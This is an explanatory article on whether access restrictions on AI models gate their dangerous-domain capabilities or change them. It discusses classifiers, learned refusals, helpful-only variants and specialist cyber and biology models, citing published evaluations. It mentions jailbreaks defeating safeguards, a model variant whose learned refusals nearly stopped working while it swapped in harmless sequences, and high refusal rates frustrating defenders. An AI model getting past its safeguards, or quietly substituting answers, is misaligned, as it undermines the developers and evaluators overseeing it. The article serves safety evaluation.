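# Whether access restrictions change an AI model's capabilities or only gate them

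## What an access restriction does and what counts as a capability

An access restriction on an AI model is any measure that makes the model's help in a sensitive field, such as virology or computer intrusion, depend on who asks, what they ask for, or some signal in the input. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use such restrictions because much of what helps a vaccine laboratory or a network defender would also help an attacker. Such knowledge is usually called "dual-use". The restriction acts as a gate that lets only some requests reach the model's full ability.

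Developers often claim that an access restriction changes the conditions of access but not the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. It described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors the same way.

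Developers rely on the claim that a restriction only gates a model's abilities when they apply one version's safety test results to another. Anthropic, for example, ran its automated check for misaligned behaviour on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly, since the underlying model was the same. If the claim is true, anyone who gets past the restriction, whether by a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) or by stealing the model, has the full ability, and the developer should plan for the ability as measured with the gate open. If the restriction also weakened the ability, a breach would do less harm than that measurement suggests. It is also possible that the training that installed the restriction taught the model something about the hazardous field, in which case theft of the restricted version would do more harm than theft of the unrestricted one.

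### Where a restriction acts

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, and repeating this produces text. During pre-training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of writing and gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Facts about chemistry, for example, end up in the weights because they help with that prediction.

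Post-training follows and consists of fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. All of these stages change the same weights, and no part of the weights is reserved for knowledge or for conduct, so training a model to behave differently could, in principle, disturb what it is able to do. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights at any point in this process.

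Some restrictions leave the model's weights unchanged. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, reads the request or the draft answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. It can also send the request to another model. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. The user then gets a worse answer, though it may still be decent.

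Learned refusal is different because the developer trains it into the model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. In the supervised stage, OpenAI adds the text of the safety policy to a prompt, has a reasoning model answer it, and uses a second model to discard unsafe answers. It then trains on the remaining answers paired with the original prompt, without the policy text, so that the model learns to follow the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement stage, every answer gets a reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* grades helpfulness and *s* grades safety, each from 0 to 1. A detailed and dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A harmless general overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, more than a curt refusal would, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

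An example in the same paper illustrates how little a refusal may reveal about a model's knowledge. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which the company had trained to refuse outright, fully answered a technically worded question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. The information was in the weights both times, but the model interpreted the asker's intent differently.

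A refusal can also depend on a signal, such as a code in the input or the status of the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to have an adjustable refusal boundary, which it can make more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The weights change once, during training. Afterwards, the same weights serve flagged and unflagged users, and only the signal varies. Comparing the two groups on one checkpoint can therefore show how the gate behaves, but finding out what installing the gate did to the model requires a comparison with a checkpoint from before that training.

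Finally, a developer may keep a separate version for vetted users. That version may differ only in its filters, or it may be another model altogether. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a pair of the first kind, two configurations with identical weights. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offers some security teams "more cyber capable or permissive models", which could mean looser restrictions, a stronger model, or both.

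Two other methods aim to leave the model without the hazardous knowledge. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the corpus before pre-training, so that the model never learns that knowledge. Whether either method works is an empirical question, but both are intended to reduce capability, whereas any reduction caused by a gate would be a side effect.

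| Method | Where it acts | Do the weights change? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks or reroutes | On requests and answers | No | Withhold the ability |
| Learned refusal | Post-training | Yes | Withhold the ability |
| Refusal conditional on a signal or on user status | Post-training, then a signal at the time of use | Yes in training; no further change when the signal changes | Withhold it from some users |
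| Separate version for vetted users | On which model or filters a user reaches | Depends on the version | Grant it to some users |
| Unlearning | Training of a finished model | Yes | Remove the knowledge |
| Filtering of training data | The pre-training corpus | They form differently from the start | Keep the knowledge from forming |

### Capability with the gate open and with it shut

To ask whether a restriction changed a capability, one needs two quantities that everyday talk about what a model "can do" runs together. Let C(*m*) be the underlying capability of a model *m* on some set of tasks: the best score that anyone can get from it under a stated elicitation effort, with the safeguards removed. Elicitation means the prompting, tools or training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can already do. Let E(*m*, *s*) be the expressed capability, the score that a user actually gets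 with safeguards *s* in place. If *B* is the set of elicitation methods that the stated effort allows, then

C(*m*) = the maximum, over all *b* in *B*, of score(*m*, *b*, no safeguards).

The stated effort matters more than it might seem to. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure. One who allows a hundred independent attempts, and can recognise a right answer, will record a success about 87% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026)

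 asks in its title, and part of its answer is to sort tasks by a model's chance of solving them within a compute budget. Below a vanishingly small bound, a task counts as out of reach. Above a chosen threshold, the model can solve it reliably, and in the band between them a success may be a lucky guess. Two evaluators with different thresholds will report different capabilities for one checkpoint. That does no harm to a before-and-after comparison as long as the effort is the same on both sides.

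Training needs a tighter limit when it is used for elicitation, because with enough of it an evaluator could teach the model the task from scratch. The evaluation would then measure what the model learned from that training, not a capability it already had.

A low E is weak evidence of a low C. For example, *Learned but Not Expressed* (March 2026) found no instance of the type of solution it was looking for in 300 ordinary generations from three models (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.2%), although targeted elicitation could recover such content from the models. The study was observational, so it documents the gap but doesn't isolate the cause.

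Now take a model *m*₀ and its restricted counterpart *m*₁. If the restriction is a classifier, the two have the same weights, C is the same by construction, and only E moves. The developers' claim is then true, and nearly trivial. The real uncertainty concerns restrictions that training puts into the weights, and there C could go any of four ways:

- It stays the same. Training changed when the model answers and nothing else that the test can detect.
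- It falls. The updates may have damaged something that good answers depended on. Or the refusal may simply be too stubborn for the stated effort, which looks the same from outside.
- It rises. The training examples may have carried knowledge of the field, or the developer may have continued ordinary training at the same time.
- It rises in one domain and falls in another, and an average over both hides the change.

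A fall in a model's capability under an access restriction would contradict the claim that the restriction leaves capability unchanged, but not the narrower claim that it adds no new knowledge. Only a rise in capability would count against both claims.

In an invented example, a model without safeguards gets 140 of 200 biology questions right under the agreed effort, so C = 70%. The developer then trains it to refuse some requests. The new model refuses 120 of the questions and gets 56 of the other 80 right, so E = 28%. It still gets 70% of the questions it answers right, which is some evidence that its capability is unchanged, but not conclusive, because those questions are probably the milder ones. Evaluators then remove the refusals and repeat the full test. A score of 139 would count as no detectable change, since the sampling error on a difference between two such scores is about 4.6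 percentage points. A score of 118 (59%) would suggest a loss of capability, and 160 (80%) would suggest a gain.

Suppose the developer had instead put a classifier around the original model, and the classifier blocked the same 120 questions. E would again be 28%, and C would certainly be 70%. If the classifier rerouted those questions to a weaker model that got 48 of them right, E would be 104 out of 200, or 52%. A reader could not work out C from E alone in any of the three cases.

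### What a model would do if it tried

Whether a capability that no user can reach is still a capability depends on what it means for a model to have one. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* gives the most developed philosophical answer, adapted from the literature on human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

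They reach this by starting from a simpler view, which they take to be the working assumption of most practitioners, that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some conditions. This view wrongly counts coincidental success as evidence of ability. For example, a model that has memorised a test's answers will pass it reliably, and a model told to output 57 whatever the question will always be right when asked for the sum of 23 and 34.

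On the amended account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Such output counts as "trying", which doesn't imply that the model has a will. The proposed behavioural test for trying is to vary the input. The output should change if the variation matters to the task (23 becomes 24) and stay the same if it doesn't ("plus" replaces "+"). Evaluators discard the answers that fail this test and score the rest.

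A refusal is an output directed at something other than the task, so on this account it is discarded and counts neither for nor against the ability. This is a principled reason to score a model only on the questions it didn't refuse. But Harding and Sharadin are wary of claims about ability where the model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and that concern applies to the invented example.

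They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else, such as sampling settings, hidden instructions and content filters, as background conditions. So on their view, if a filter stops every harmful output, the system made up of model and filter lacks the harmful ability, but the model keeps its general ability and lacks only a "deployment-specific" one. Philosophers say that such a general ability is masked. Someone facing a vase in thick, well-secured bubble wrap can't break it there and then, but still has the general ability to break vases. The person doesn't have to relearn anything once the wrapping comes off, which is roughly what a developer means by saying that a restriction only gates a capability.

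Learned refusal fits this account less well. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train refusals when they wrote, mostly changes how often a model tries a task and not how well it does when it tries. They reason that the method changes the weights little compared with earlier training, that its algorithms penalise large shifts in output, and that both further fine-tuning and suitable prompts easily undo its effects. These are plausible reasons to expect the model's performance when it tries to stay the same, but they are not measurements of it. They also apply better to light training than to training by a developer who works hard to make refusals robust.

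The paper itself raises a deeper problem. Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try. We would want to say that the ability was gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. One possible repair, borrowed from earlier work on human abilities, is to require that some suitable action be practically available to the model. For a model that produces text, the paper treats availability as the probability of producing that text. Ability then comes in degrees, and as a refusal gets deeper it gradually becomes a real loss of ability. The effort needed to get past the refusal is therefore part of the finding. A footnote suggests something close to this, using the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out a capability as a proxy for how hard it is to elicit.

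On their account, fine-tuning produces a new model, so strictly speaking no one can remove a trained refusal and test the same model again. An evaluator tests a closely related model and infers from how little training it took that the ability was already there. A helpful-only variant, a version without learned refusals or filters that developers keep for testing, is therefore useful evidence about a restricted model but not quite a direct measurement of it. The vetted version is a less reliable substitute. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. It also reports that the model still refuses malicious coding requests, so the model's scores in such areas could fall short of C.

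Some evaluators have good reason to look only at what users can obtain. A filter that works protects people whether or not the model behind it has a masked ability. Users of a commercial product control little beyond their own prompts, and Harding and Sharadin accept that the model's ability in a specific deployment is often the one that matters. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. A model that can't write malware by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to produce some.

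E is a weak measure on its own because it varies with how hard the user pushes, and a determined attacker may drive it up towards C. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that they can be caught. C and E also inform different decisions. OpenAI relied on C when it strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections after judging that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Whether those protections are strong enough depends on E, measured against people who are trying to raise it.

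## The same model tested with its safeguards on and off

Testing a model with its safeguards on and with them off is the most direct way to separate what it can do from what users can get from it. If only the classifiers change, the weights and the underlying capability stay the same, so the gap between the two scores measures how much the classifiers withhold. If evaluators also remove learned refusals, they are usually comparing two sets of weights. That comparison provides more information about how the restriction affected the model, but it is harder to interpret.

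### Cyber tests with the safeguards on, relaxed and off

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the simplest commercial example because they differ only in their safeguards, as do their 5.2 successors of November 2026. Before the June 2026 launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks in a mode where the classifiers blocked responses outright instead of passing requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. Anthropic said that Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model at the time. Expressed capability can evidently be zero while underlying capability is very high. However, nobody tried to get around the classifiers in these tests, so the zero result applies to users who ask openly and stop when first blocked.

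When ordinary users ask Fable 5 about restricted topics, Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 doesn't have the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The public's expressed capability on these topics is therefore roughly whatever Opus 4.8 can do. Anthropic tells users whenever a fallback happens, so evaluators can see which answers came from the weaker model and set them aside. A safeguard that made answers worse without notice would be much harder to handle, because its effects would look like ordinary limits in the model's ability.

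In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and the company describes performance in those sessions as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. That is expected, since the two share the same weights and the classifier never fired in those sessions. The 95% is an average across all users' sessions, so fallbacks could have been almost daily for a virologist and absent for a web developer.

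Anthropic can also remove the classifiers one field at a time. It planned to give some biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. The model would then have the same underlying capability in each field for every customer, but its expressed capability would vary by customer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has figures for a gate that is only partly open. Daybreak Blue is an access level for vetted security teams. OpenAI describes its access programmes as more permissive configurations, which suggests the same weights without quite saying so, whereas OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and GPT Cyber models are specialist versions that receive extra training. The card compares task completion under standard access and under Daybreak Blue:

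| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming (authorised attacks that test defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, is clearly weaker at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. It solved 34 of 226 challenges from the security firm Irregular, while GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Yet under standard access the older model scores slightly higher on both rows of tasks, and the newer one leads only under Daybreak Blue. Ranking the models by what the public can get from them would therefore put them in the wrong order. Results under Daybreak Blue don't measure underlying capability either. Even with that access, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced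 cyber requests, and OpenAI presents that low figure as a sign that the remaining safeguards work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to measuring underlying capability by disabling the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that experts had reviewed for security and that had no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's accompanying blog post, both Astra models compromised the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models extra starting access.

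AISI warns that these results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where the safeguards are on. A success with the safeguards off shows that the model has at least that much capability under those conditions, regardless of how the public version would respond to the same request. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence about its capability, since it might have succeeded with more attempts or better tools.

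### Six configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra

In biology, the fullest comparison of a model with and without safeguards comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and tests models for developers before release. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before the public launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards. Some had the full production safeguards. Others had OpenAI's biology classifiers turned off but kept any refusals the model had learned. A helpful-only variant, which SecureBio calls "railfree," had neither the classifiers nor the learned refusals, and OpenAI never released it.

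SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Human experts average 21.6%. Four of the GPT-6.2 Astra variants scored between about 59% and 62%. The first variant with the classifiers off scored about 61% on both this test and an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. On other tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and very specialised biological knowledge.

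The four variants' scores on the virology test are within three points of each other, but the difference may be real. SecureBio repeats each test at least ten times, and for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, it reported a margin of error of only 0.3 points on that test. If GPT-6.2 Astra's scores varied as little between runs, chance alone would not explain a three-point spread, which is also as wide as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. The spread doesn't necessarily mean that the variants differ in their knowledge of virology, however, because the scores leave out refused questions and the variants may have refused different ones.

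Refusals varied far more than knowledge scores did. Companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences for dangerous ones, and SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion benchmark tests whether an AI agent can get past such screening. Refusal rates on it covered the whole possible range:

| Configuration | Biology classifiers | Learned refusals | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three production configurations | On | Present | 100% |
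| First variant with classifiers off | Off | Present, but rarely active | 2.1% |
| Updated variant with classifiers off | Off | Present | 100% |
| Railfree variant | Off | Removed | 0% |

The 2.1% figure surprised SecureBio because earlier pre-release models with their classifiers off, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk but notes that a user could still apply the help to a harmful sequence. It sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations a week later. The new variant with classifiers off refused every request.

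The public would not have noticed this, because the production configurations refused every request on this benchmark throughout the assessment. System-level blocks produced those refusals and hid that the model's own refusals had almost stopped working. An expressed score of zero therefore reveals little about its cause. SecureBio found the weakness only because it could switch off the system-level blocks and leave the model's own refusals in place. The model's own refusals matter because an attacker may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for trusted users.

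The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, compared with 72.8% for the railfree version of GPT-6 Astra. On ReproBAIT, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers, it reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the reference performance, depending on the tool.

GPT-5.6 Sol had shown much the same pattern in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests with OpenAI's system-level biology filters off, so any refusals came from the model itself. The launch candidate refused the screening-evasion task, while the railfree version of the same checkpoint set a then-record score on it. The launch candidate still beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks. In a protein-design workflow, it refused the highest-level planning steps but had the best results so far on every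 task it attempted.

A model that refuses every prompt on one benchmark may still answer hazardous prompts on another. SecureBio has a separate test, BioTIER, for how well a model tells hazardous biology questions from benign ones. The released GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. A safeguarded configuration of GPT-6 Astra refused more of both kinds, declining 82.9% of the high-risk prompts and answering 95.3% of the safe ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that one model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so tests with safeguards on and off should happen close together.

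### Whether the helpful-only version has the same weights

SecureBio describes its GPT-6.2 Astra variants as sharing "the same underlying model checkpoint". This can be true of variants that differ only in their classifiers, but it is less plausible for the railfree variant. A version without learned refusals should have different weights, unless some signal in the input turns the refusals off. Such a signal is possible, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a refusal boundary that it can adjust, but that adjustment was meant to make the model refuse more.

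OpenAI's description of a helpful-only "checkpoint" and "a new helpful-only model" for GPT-6 Astra, with separately listed scores, suggests that this model has separate weights. SecureBio's phrase for GPT-5.6 Sol, a railfree version of the launch checkpoint, could mean either separate weights or the same weights with safeguards off. The most natural conclusion is that a railfree variant is closely related to the restricted model but probably isn't the same model with its safeguards switched off.

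These phrases leave unclear how OpenAI made the railfree variant, which affects what a comparison can establish. If OpenAI took a checkpoint from before the refusal training and finished it without that training, equal scores would be good evidence that refusal training caused no loss that the test could detect. If it instead took the finished model and trained the refusals away, the variant might have inherited any damage from refusal training, and equal scores would not reveal a loss common to both models. The extra training might also have repaired such damage or taught the model something new.

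The same doubt applies to the updated variant with the classifiers off, whose refusals went from 2.1% to 100% within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, reports that the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. That may be the change SecureBio observed. It could have been a short round of training, in which case SecureBio tested two checkpoints, or a different setting on the same checkpoint.

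There is a little direct evidence on whether a restricted model and its helpful-only relative differ in skill. OpenAI ran both versions of GPT-6 Astra on four tests of prediction in biology:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (mean *R*²) | 0.40 | 0.35 | Higher |
| Coronavirus cell entry (composite score) | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
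| Evolution of bacterial viruses and their hosts (negative log-likelihood) | 13.13 | 12.58 | Lower |
| Protein binding | 0.0% | 0.0% | Higher |

The helpful-only version scores slightly higher than the refusal-trained version on two tests and slightly lower on one. Both score zero on the fourth, which OpenAI has since retired as flawed. If refusal training had badly damaged the model's ability in biology, the helpful-only version should have scored higher on every test. The results mildly support the claim that the restriction only gates the capability. But these tests depend heavily on data analysis and scientific software, so they could easily miss a narrow loss of hands-on virology knowledge, the kind refusal training is most likely to affect.

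The screening-evasion benchmark would be more relevant, but a version that refuses every request produces no score to compare with the railfree one. The early GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused almost nothing, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison either, because it sometimes swapped in harmless sequences and so answered a different question.

### How refusals distort a score

SecureBio corrects its knowledge scores for refusals by dividing the number of right answers by the number of questions the model answered. This is better than marking refusals as wrong, which would make the scores partly a measure of the model's willingness to answer. But the correction gives the model's true score only if the refused questions were, on average, as easy for it as the rest.

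A hypothetical model could correctly answer 60 of 100 questions if it tried them all. It refuses 40, of which it could have answered 18, and gets 42 of the remaining 60 right. Its raw score is 42%, its refusal-corrected score is 70% (42 out of 60), and its true score is 60%. The correction overshoots by ten points because the questions the model refused were harder for it on average than the ones it answered. This pattern seems likely in practice, since the most hazardous questions in a biology test may well be among the most specialised.

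The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let *r* be the share of questions refused, *a* the model's accuracy on the questions it answers, and *b* the accuracy it would have had on the others. The true score is (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, and the corrected score is simply *a*. Subtracting one from the other gives

corrected score − true score = *r*(*a* − *b*).

In the invented case, the error is 0.4 × (70% − 45%), or ten percentage points. The error is zero if the model refuses nothing or if the refused questions are as hard as the others. If the refused questions are easier, the corrected score is too low.

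The formula offers one possible explanation for the spread among the GPT-6.2 Astra variants. If one variant refused 12% of the virology questions, and its accuracy on those would have been 25 points lower than on the questions it answered, its corrected score would be three points higher than that of an equally knowledgeable variant that refused nothing. The refusal rate and accuracy gap are invented but plausible. Two variants with different abilities could also have matching corrected scores. The close agreement on this test is therefore good evidence of equal knowledge only to the extent that the variants refused few questions or refused the same ones.

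In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions on a test about human pathogens and scored 64.7%. Only GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the test, and Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90%, had higher corrected scores. Opus 4 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on molecular biology after refusing over half of that test. These results don't establish that Opus 4 was better at biology, because the questions it refused may have been harder. If the refused pathogen questions were ten points harder than the ones it answered, leaving out nine in ten questions would inflate its score by nine points. SecureBio fades the chart markers of models that refused more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign above 90%.

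It can also be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the attempts at an earlier screening-evasion task, but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On one protein-design task, it made a refusal statement in every run, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio excluded any run with a refusal statement from the corrected score, even when the rest of the answer earned credit. This rule is consistent, but it discards evidence of ability and left no runs to score on the protein-design task. GPT-6.2 Astra's substitutions cause the opposite problem, because they count as honest attempts when only refusals are tallied.

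OpenAI corrects its own scores differently. It counts every refusal it detects as a right answer, which gives a deliberate upper bound. The invented model would get 82% under this rule, so its true score of 60% would lie somewhere between the raw 42% and the ceiling. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published both ends of the range on four laboratory tests. The middle column below is what SecureBio's method would give, worked out from OpenAI's two figures on the assumption that refusals earned nothing in the raw score:

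| Test | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The thresholds are levels of expert performance that OpenAI uses as warning signs. On three of the tests, the way refusals are counted does not affect whether the model reaches the threshold. It does on the test of tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. GPT-6 Astra got 38 of that test's 60 questions right and refused or sidestepped another 16, so its true score could lie on either side of the threshold. OpenAI noticed that some of its upper bounds had jumped since earlier models, and attributed this mostly to more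 frequent refusals rather than new ability. Without that explanation, a reader comparing the adjusted scores of successive models could mistake stricter safety training for a rapid gain in biological skill.

Scoring a helpful-only version on every question avoids having to guess how the model would have answered the questions it refused. If classifiers caused all the refusals, switching them off also avoids this guessing and leaves the weights unchanged. If the refusals came from training, the evaluator can get a biased score for the model in question or a complete score for a related model, and should ideally report both.

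## Restricted versions that receive extra training

Some vetted customers get a different model from the public one. OpenAI's specialist models for cybersecurity and biology have had further training that its public models lack, whereas Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5. OpenAI uses the label "trusted access" both for these specialist models and for ordinary models with relaxed filters, so it can mean fewer refusals, new capability, or both. If it brings new capability, the restricted and public models differ in more than their filters, and test results for one don't necessarily hold for the other.

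### OpenAI's cyber models

In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes safeguards for users verified as security professionals. In April it added a specialist model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model as a version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary" and "enables new capabilities", such as binary reverse engineering, which means working out what compiled software does without its source code. "Enables" could mean that GPT-5.4 was unable to do this or only that it refused to. OpenAI also wrote that it had fine-tuned the model for "additional cyber capabilities", which suggests some added skill, but it published no scores with the announcement. It gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate.

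In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access:

- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for everyone.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, for vetted defenders. The classifiers block less, but they still stop activity such as credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group doing work such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems). OpenAI trained this model to refuse less, and it requires stronger verification.

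Moving from the first level to the second changes the filters, while moving to the third changes the weights. OpenAI illustrated the difference with two requests about a published software flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration exploit. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one but declined to run it against a live server, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do. OpenAI chose these examples, but they suggest that the third level mainly made the model more willing to help, since the second-level model had already done the harder part of the work. OpenAI likewise said the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" and might not beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

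That description was out of date within seven weeks. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as "both more permissive and more capable". It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, where agents try to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, it scored 39.5% against 25.95%. On SEC-bench Pro, which involves longer searches for flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. The name GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore covers two models, and OpenAI described only the later one as more capable.

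In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red gave access to specialist models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to perform better. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

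OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing authentication:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol made a difference of only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model itself. But the same change led it to complete most requests for proof-of-concept exploits. Whether a refusal comes from the model or from the system-level safeguards evidently depends on the request. The jump to 95% came with new weights, but it measures how often the model answers requests, and many of those answers may still be bad.

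On tests of skill, the extra training had mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test, when each agent had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600 turns. Refusals probably do not explain GPT-5.6-Cyber's lower scores, because it rarely refuses. It generally uses more tokens, which may explain some of the ExploitBench result, because a model that works at greater length is more likely to run out of turns. An evaluator could therefore find a loss of capability at one turn limit and very little at another.

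OpenAI also trained its latest specialist model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026), to stay within the scope that researchers set. Access has become stricter too. According to OpenAI's help page from late November, Daybreak Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further, separate approval. Choosing Daybreak Red in a request doesn't switch the user to another model, according to the page. Because the access tier and the model are separate settings, a published score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

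### GPT-Rosalind-5.5

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for life-science research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 3, 2026) has the most detailed comparison so far between a restricted specialist model and the public model it came from. OpenAI made the restricted model by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. It also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, which GPT-5.5 might decline, and made vetted access the primary safeguard. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's learned cyber safeguards.

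The card compares the two models on tests of useful research work and on tests that OpenAI uses to judge the risk of severe harm. These are the main results, ordered by the size of the change:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | 53.3% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
| Labwork Bench (how changes to a protocol affect its outcome) | 63.2% | 55.8% | +7.4 |
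| LifeSciBench (realistic research tasks, judged by experts) | 63.4% | 58.8% | +4.6 |
| Biorisk knowledge (multiple choice) | 81.1% | 78.3% | +2.8 |
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | +2.4 |
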